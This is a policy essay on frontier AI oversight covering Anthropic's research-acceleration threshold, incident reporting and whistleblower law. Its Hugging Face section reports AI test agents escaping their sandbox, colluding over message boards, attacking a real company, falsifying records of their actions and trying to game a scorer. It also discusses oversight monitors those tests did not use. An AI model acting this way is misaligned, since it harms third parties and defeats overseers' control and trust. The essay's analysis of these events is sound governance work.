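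All three conditions require judgement. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and people can disagree about what is plausible or likely. The text also does not specify how to measure capabilities in aggregate or what to do when the margin of error includes two.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the manager in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment and also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the company's trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. Anthropic doesn't have to give advance notice, so it could change a threshold and apply the new one the same day.

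Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance either. In 2024, it replaced its prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that tests chosen early might miss new dangers or be overly cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed frequently. This is a serious objection because models outgrow tests quickly, but a company can add a better test and still report the result of the one it promised.

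The wording of the threshold has changed too. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised this threshold in April and again in July. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI, because steady progress gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. That reason is sensible, but the change took effect a week before 15 July, the date of the models that the August report assessed. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the change if its measurements had been different.

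### The dispute over the factor of two

In its August report, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration below a factor of two but acknowledged privately that it might be higher. According to Brinsa, its private central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

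METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR called an early warning. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

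Anthropic's best argument for "not yet" is that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up. In August, the company was fairly confident of this, although it thought AI had become important in sustaining the faster pace. METR partly agreed, judging that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It also acknowledged that a slow stretch for Anthropic before then could make the later increase look bigger than it was. The policy guards against this by requiring progress to be double the fastest earlier rate as well as the expected one.

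However, nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The policy also requires only that AI's contribution be plausible, and it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from its November study that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic had also had some warning, since METR criticised its February report in May for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

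A rule about uncertainty would have made the decision easier to check. The confidence interval for METR's benchmark estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8. This result would have met the first condition if Anthropic had promised to act once the top of such an interval passed two, but not if it had promised to wait until the bottom did. A cautious company would choose the top for an early warning, but either rule would stop it from deciding after seeing the number.

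### The November filing

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in the prospectus for its planned share sale, and Zinner compared three versions of that document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

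A day earlier, Anthropic had said in a safety report on its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the safety report assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the filing looked ahead to Anthropic's future progress.

A company has good reason to act on expectations, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and waiting for the scores may mean acting too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a score. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but they were among the material that Anthropic removed from its study.

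Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may be why the statement appeared there first. People who follow AI safety but don't read securities filings could easily have missed it.

### What Anthropic must do next

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and systematically test how its models behave. It also aims to get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. It would report on all this, with review by at least one disinterested outsider.

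The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. Under them, a developer at this stage should be able to make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, in which case it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and lacks strong safety measures.

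It is unclear whether the November statement brings the first promise closer. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not count, and the company gave no date for the models it expects, so outsiders can't tell whether one is imminent.

### The February revision and its critics

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* imposed stricter consequences, allowing the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In 2025, the policy already included a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Less than nine months after giving up its unconditional commitment on deployment and storage, Anthropic announced that it had met the current version of that threshold.

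Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the most careless companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It replaced the old commitment with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, against which it would grade its own progress.

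*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, gives the revision qualified support. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company won't keep. It values the new reports, though they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It also worries that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

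Chris Painter, METR's policy director, raised a different objection when TIME reported the change. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The 2026 dispute somewhat supports this concern. Even with a numerical threshold of two, the public learned from a revised paragraph in a prospectus that Anthropic had crossed it, and the company was still working out what that implied.

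The argument about competitors is a strong reason for a single company not to pause. It is a weaker reason to let that company judge whether it has met its own threshold, because Anthropic would lose little ground to competitors if outsiders made that judgment.

OpenAI made a similar change earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes. Google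 DeepMind has likewise argued in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless developers adopt them widely.

### Rules that would bind a developer

SB 53 does little to stop a developer from moving a threshold. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently relax a threshold, release a model and publish the change afterwards. The experience with drug trials suggests stricter rules:

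1. Before testing a model, the developer registers the threshold, the tests and the method of analysis with an outside body. The entry states how the developer will treat a result whose margin of error includes the threshold.
2. A change that loosens a threshold takes effect only after a notice period, perhaps 90 days, and does not apply to models already in testing. A change that tightens one can take effect immediately.
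3. After any change, the developer reports its next results under both the old and new wording.
4. If the evidence is disputed, someone outside the company decides whether the developer has met the threshold.
5. The developer states in advance what it will do at the threshold, and cannot weaken this after reaching it.

Under these rules, Anthropic could still have revised its research threshold in July, but its August report would have had to apply the April wording as well, so readers could see whether the revision changed the answer. The company would also have had to say, before calculating the figure of 1.97, whether a result that close to two counted as two.

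These rules would sometimes hold a developer to a bad test. The third rule limits the damage by letting the developer publish a better test alongside the old one and explain why the results differ. The outside body could also waive a threshold that had plainly become useless, as long as it published its reasons.

A company that adopted the rules on its own could lose ground to rivals, so the rules would work best as law for every frontier developer. Anthropic's own policy supports something close to this. It recommends that third parties oversee all relevant developers, decide which ones must make a case that their systems are safe, and judge whether each case is adequate.

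## Reporting and investigating incidents

A developer can set thresholds only for dangers it has thought of. Accidents and near misses reveal others, as long as they are reported and their causes investigated. Aviation probably has the best system for this. Airlines must report accidents, individuals can report near misses in confidence, and an agency separate from the regulator investigates the causes.

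### How aviation learns from accidents

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

American aviation has separate channels for accidents and near misses. An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. It must also preserve the wreckage and records.

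Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report lesser mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that NASA collects these reports in confidence for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but many pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA cannot punish anyone, and its staff remove names before sharing what they learn. The FAA generally waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule by mistake and reported it within ten days. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations get no such protection.

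When Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967, it put the board inside the Department of Transportation, whose own mistakes could contribute to accidents. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress took the NTSB out in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies (quoted in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*). The board used this independence after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, when it blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision of factory workers and also found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance, argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

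The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena documents, question witnesses under oath and inspect any relevant equipment. It also relies on the companies it investigates, because an aircraft's manufacturer usually knows it best. Company engineers can join an investigation, but the NTSB excludes lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis.

Federal law bars the use of the board's reports, including its findings on cause, in lawsuits for damages. This keeps investigators out of disputes over money and gives companies and crews less reason to withhold evidence. Victims can still sue. Their lawyers can use the investigators' factual reports, which contain measurements and other evidence, and hire experts to argue about the cause.

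The NTSB cannot regulate or penalise, as its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) acknowledges, so it depends on others to adopt its recommendations. They have adopted 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. Another 1,143 were still open in September 2025. The board itself decides when to close a recommendation, and closing one usually takes several years.

The response to a January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people shows how unevenly safety recommendations can be adopted. Less than six weeks after the collision, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter routes near the airport, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The final report in early 2026 made 50 recommendations. Six months later, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026), the board's chair complained that many serious safety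 gaps remained.

### What AI developers must report

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

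| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Injury or death after model theft or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or deception as described above | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Deception only |
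| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by that office | Deception only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency agency and attorney general | Developer need not tell the public | Deception only |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Reports are confidential | Generally no, but a breach counts even if it injures nobody |
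| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control, catastrophic harm, or deception as described above | None in the sponsor's summary | Commerce Department official, and state attorneys general who opt in | No public release in the sponsor's summary | Yes, for access to weights, loss of control and deception |

The FRONTIER Act would require a report when a model is stolen or uncontrolled, even if it hasn't hurt anyone, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. Its triggers would therefore catch more near misses. The Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties. Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. The department would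 have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious cases.

None of these rules is mainly meant to inform the public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Even someone who saw every report could misread them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a harmful AI system can look the same in incident data as one that many people use, so analysts also need to know how widely each system is used.

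### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents for their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They injured nobody and obtained a limited amount of private data.

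OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and news reports give this sequence:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and others reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled the next warning did not grasp how important this was.
- **4 to 8 July:** Agents overloaded an internal OpenAI service. Security staff rebuilt it, which also cleared the agents' message board, and OpenAI resumed testing. The agents soon set up a new board.
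- **10 to 13 July:** The agents attacked Hugging Face, which cut off their access on the 13th.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the breach. It had already reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI led its staff to investigate the agents.
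- **20 July:** OpenAI connected its agents to the breach.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

Hugging Face found the attack first and stopped it six days before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI's first public account, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, left this unclear because it mentioned its own security team's discovery before Hugging Face's and gave no dates for either. OpenAI later estimated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already had such monitors in July but had not applied them to these tests.

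OpenAI spoke to law enforcement and other authorities about the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But an official from California's emergency services office told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, as Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena had been more tentative in July. They thought the deception category might apply, since the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. However, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did, and the increase in catastrophic risk was hard to establish.

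Later evidence strengthened the case for a report. METR found that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions and had succeeded in small ways in about 7 percent of the records it examined. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents, if similarly misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. OpenAI's duty to report thus depended partly on facts that emerged only after weeks of investigation. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report unexpected events first and settle what they mean afterwards.

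The EU's code seems to fit the case better, because it calls for a report within five days of a company learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But about 95 percent of the attacking agents METR identified ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the AI Act's duties may not apply to such a model. The European Commission also could not yet enforce those duties in July.

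### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI ran its own investigation with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), the company's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. OpenAI also invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days on its premises. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

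The reviewers and OpenAI agreed that the review would cover seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI chose the period the reviewers would study, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation, and how the agents had learned in training to behave this way.

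OpenAI had locked away the main model after the attack, so the reviewers could not question it. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They had about 1,300 records to study, many of them millions of words long, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's work but was not confident it would have caught them.

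Even on these terms, the review corrected an important error in news reports, which had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to score the tasks as properly solved. OpenAI also gave the reviewers more data when they pointed out gaps, and METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

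On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the reviewers published 91 pages. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's July report had contained more technical evidence. According to Mission Local, Reuters in September linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed.

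### What an independent investigator would have added

An investigator with the NTSB's powers would have chosen its own questions. The most important question METR could not pursue is why the warnings in late May and early July did not stop the tests. An investigator could have asked the team that saw the first warning who they told, asked managers why they resumed testing after rebuilding the service, and read the messages between them. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

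It could also have required OpenAI to preserve evidence. An order after 21 July would have come too late to save the messages that staff cleared in early July, before they recognised the messages' significance. Preserving such evidence would require developers to keep records routinely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that they retain logs of what agents do, documentation of the system and information about the tools it can use.

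Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic found its models' three break-ins only when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. A shared investigator could have asked every developer to run the same search and compared the results. It could then have followed up on its recommendations for years, as the NTSB does.

A government investigator might not have been faster or more expert than METR. METR published about six weeks after the attack, while the NTSB took a year to complete its investigation of the Washington collision. Few experts work outside the developers, so a government investigator would probably need METR's help. It could use the same people and guarantee that the company could not limit their questions.

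### Proposals for an investigation board

MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asked the administration to open an independent investigation after the attack. In September, Arnold and Llerena called for a permanent federal body modelled on the NTSB. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that this body could compel documents and testimony and would bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could investigate only after clearly defined events and would have to limit its investigation to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that a company did not face several investigations at once.

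In July, Sen. Warner's office (2026) published a bill that would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. If the FRONTIER Act also passed, the same department would oversee frontier developers. In any investigation, the board might then have to criticise officials in its own department, an arrangement Congress abandoned for transport in 1974.

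The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government and industry and no subpoena power. Even so, in a 2024 report on a breach of US officials' email, the board called the intrusion preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. But the department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. An AI board would be harder to disband if Congress created it as a separate agency.

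### Should reporting bring immunity?

Developers have less reason to report an incident if the report will be used against them. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and a month later Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). California's attorney general also opened an investigation. Both actions may be justified, but a competitor with an incident that outsiders haven't discovered could conclude that not reporting it is safer. METR admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stood by its conclusions.

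A hypothetical example shows how much immunity can change a developer's decision to report an incident. Suppose reporting would cost the developer $10 million in fines and lawsuits, and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering the incident if the developer keeps quiet. If they discover it, the developer pays the same $10 million plus a penalty for concealment. Keeping quiet therefore costs less on average unless the penalty exceeds $90 million. If immunity reduced the cost of reporting to $1 million, even a small penalty would make reporting cheaper. This incentive matters most for incidents like the ones Anthropic found in its records, which outsiders might never have discovered. It matters less for incidents like the July attack, which Hugging Face would have reported whatever OpenAI did.

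The argument against immunity is that it can protect careless companies. The FAA has a programme that lets airlines avoid fines if they promptly disclose a violation and correct it. In 2007, Southwest Airlines used it to report that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in dozens of aircraft, then kept flying them for days. An FAA supervisor knew and did not stop it. The FAA sought a $10.2 million fine only after two of its own inspectors had complained.

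AI developers also have different incentives from pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake usually gained nothing by making it and could have died from it. A developer may profit from testing faster with weaker safeguards, while another company bears the damage. If reporting brought full immunity, OpenAI could have escaped any penalty for ignoring its early warnings, even if investigators found its managers reckless.

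A narrower protection might bring in most of the reports without excusing negligence. If a developer reported an incident promptly and completely, the law could stop officials from using the report as evidence against it, but let them prove the same facts from logs and testimony. Staff who reported honest mistakes would get stronger protection than the company. Neither protection would cover serious harm, deliberate violations or concealment. As in aviation, the investigator's conclusions couldn't be used as evidence in damages suits, but Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI and use the agents' logs to prove its case.

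## Protection for insiders who report problems

Auditors and investigators can only examine what they know to ask for. In the invented virus case, suppose a manager has the failed test rerun with milder wording and gives the auditor only the second, passing result. The auditor has no reason to suspect an earlier test. An engineer who ran both tests knows what is missing and who withheld it. Whether the engineer tells anyone depends on who will listen, what the law protects and what the engineer is likely to lose by speaking up.

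### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did in 17 percent of cases, the media and regulators outside finance in 13 percent each, auditors in 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 7 percent.

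These figures may understate the role of employees, who may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. They also leave out undetected frauds. Employees may matter even more in AI, because outsiders can study a company's accounts and share price but have almost no public evidence about its unreleased models.

Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82 percent alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees new protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it led more of them to expose fraud, although their data covered only about two years under the law.

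Financial rewards seem to have worked better. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. These rewards are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of the industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

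Congress extended the idea to securities law in 2010. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million, and they can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. It had awarded more than $2 billion by late 2024. That total shows that tips lead to successful cases, but some of the whistleblowers would have come forward unpaid. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) offers better evidence of the rewards' effect. It compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies already exposed to similar ones under state law, and found that accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies.

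SB 53, SB 315 and the main federal proposals do not offer rewards to insiders who report problems. A share of the fines would not tempt many people under SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. Thirty percent of that is $300,000, and an engineer at a frontier developer may own stock worth millions. Fines under the FRONTIER Act could reach $1 million per violation per day, so an award of 10 to 30 percent for a violation lasting 100 days could be $10 million to $30 million.

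### Whom an employee can tell, and about what

The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 (reproduced on FindLaw) protects employees who report problems to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill from May 2025, would also protect reports to any member of Congress. None of the three expressly protects employees who report to journalists.

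Some of SB 53's protections apply only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, warns that this definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. The definition leaves out contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models and run safety tests.

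Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law. But they need reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. LawAI worries that few people could estimate such harm with any confidence, and points out that New York's general whistleblower law covers serious harm to even one person.

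The engineer in the virus case has an easier route, because any employee in California may report a suspected violation of the law to the government, including a breach of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and misleading statements. The engineer would only have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had hidden a failed test, and would not have to estimate deaths. But if a company promised little in its framework, its staff have fewer violations to report.

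Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee, but its general Whistleblower Act covers much of what that definition leaves out. As amended, the act protects any employee who in good faith tells the government about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the danger need not threaten a minimum number of deaths. The act also protects reports of SB 315 violations, though developers need not follow a framework under that law until 2028.

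The federal bill would also protect former employees and independent contractors. They could report a developer's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced model. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill might not cover evaluators hired to test models or employees who report violations of state AI law. Because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work, an unpaid embedded evaluator might also have no claim against the developer.

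### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can keep employees quiet even where the law would protect them. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and thought he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

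Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the promise not to criticise it from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from going to regulators.

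Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements that year and introduced the federal bill the following year, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed the bill.

SB 53 and SB 315 now ban contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. The federal bill would go further, since employees could not sign away their rights under it or be required to go through private arbitration before using them. A developer could apparently still pay departing staff not to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement let them talk to the authorities.

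### If the company retaliates

Suppose the engineer reports the hidden test and the company fires them. Under SB 53, the engineer must show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway. A court can block the firing while the case continues, and must consider whether letting it stand would scare other employees out of reporting problems. If the engineer wins, the court can make the company pay the engineer's legal fees.

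LawAI puts the government's penalty for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of a lawsuit. LawAI also notes that SB 53, unlike EU law, does not protect employees' relatives. In the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI, an employee might fear that reporting a problem would hurt their spouse's career as well as their own.

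SB 315's whistleblower section has no matching rules on proof or court orders, and individuals cannot sue under the Act, so Illinois employees would have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act. Under the federal bill, the engineer would first go to the Labor Department, and could then go to a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. An engineer who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. That might not cover the full loss for someone whose shares were about to vest, unless the court counted the shares as part of it.

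### Who looks into the report

Protecting the engineer does not ensure that anyone investigates the hidden test. SB 53 and SB 315 require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. These rules could work well if one manager hid the test from the others, but probably not if the whole leadership wanted it hidden.

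LawAI finds that reporting to outside authorities has uncertain results. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, the state's emergency services office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over these risks. The federal bill would not give any agency that jurisdiction. Under the bill, the Labor Department would decide whether a company punished someone for a report, while the danger itself would be left to whichever authority received the report.

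Illinois's SB 315 has a smaller problem with confidentiality. It exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to Section 30 of the Act, and the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Legislators should correct the reference before someone requests a report that could identify its author.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. An employee could send the Commerce Department a report through the Act's incident channel, which would be open to the public, but nothing in the Act would stop the company from firing them for it.

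The FRONTIER Act's sponsors know that it lacks protection against retaliation, because the bill grew out of a broader draft that included it, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte also sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). That bill went to the committee on education and the workforce, while the FRONTIER Act went to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors may have left out employment law to avoid needing a third committee's approval, but two separate bills are less likely to both pass than a single combined bill is to pass.

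The omission could also weaken state protections. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on new state obligations concerning transparency, audits and incident reporting, aimed at laws like SB 53 and SB 315. Whistleblowing is not on that list, and generally applicable laws would survive. But if a court struck down a state's requirement that developers follow their safety frameworks, employees could no longer report a developer's failure to follow its framework as a violation of that state's law.

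### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who helped train models at Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

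SB 53 would have been little help to Coxon. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. An attorney general can do little with a judgement about where the industry is heading unless it comes with evidence of a violation or a specific danger.

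Voters and legislators can use such a judgement, and Coxon reached them. His announcement had over 115 million views within two days. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. Neither company immediately replied to the AP, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered in public, which he would be unlikely to have done if Coxon had made a confidential report. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and admitted that Anthropic, despite its efforts, still had no plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned.

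Coxon also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing. Few people can afford to prove their sincerity this way, and an employee who resigns can no longer watch what the company does.

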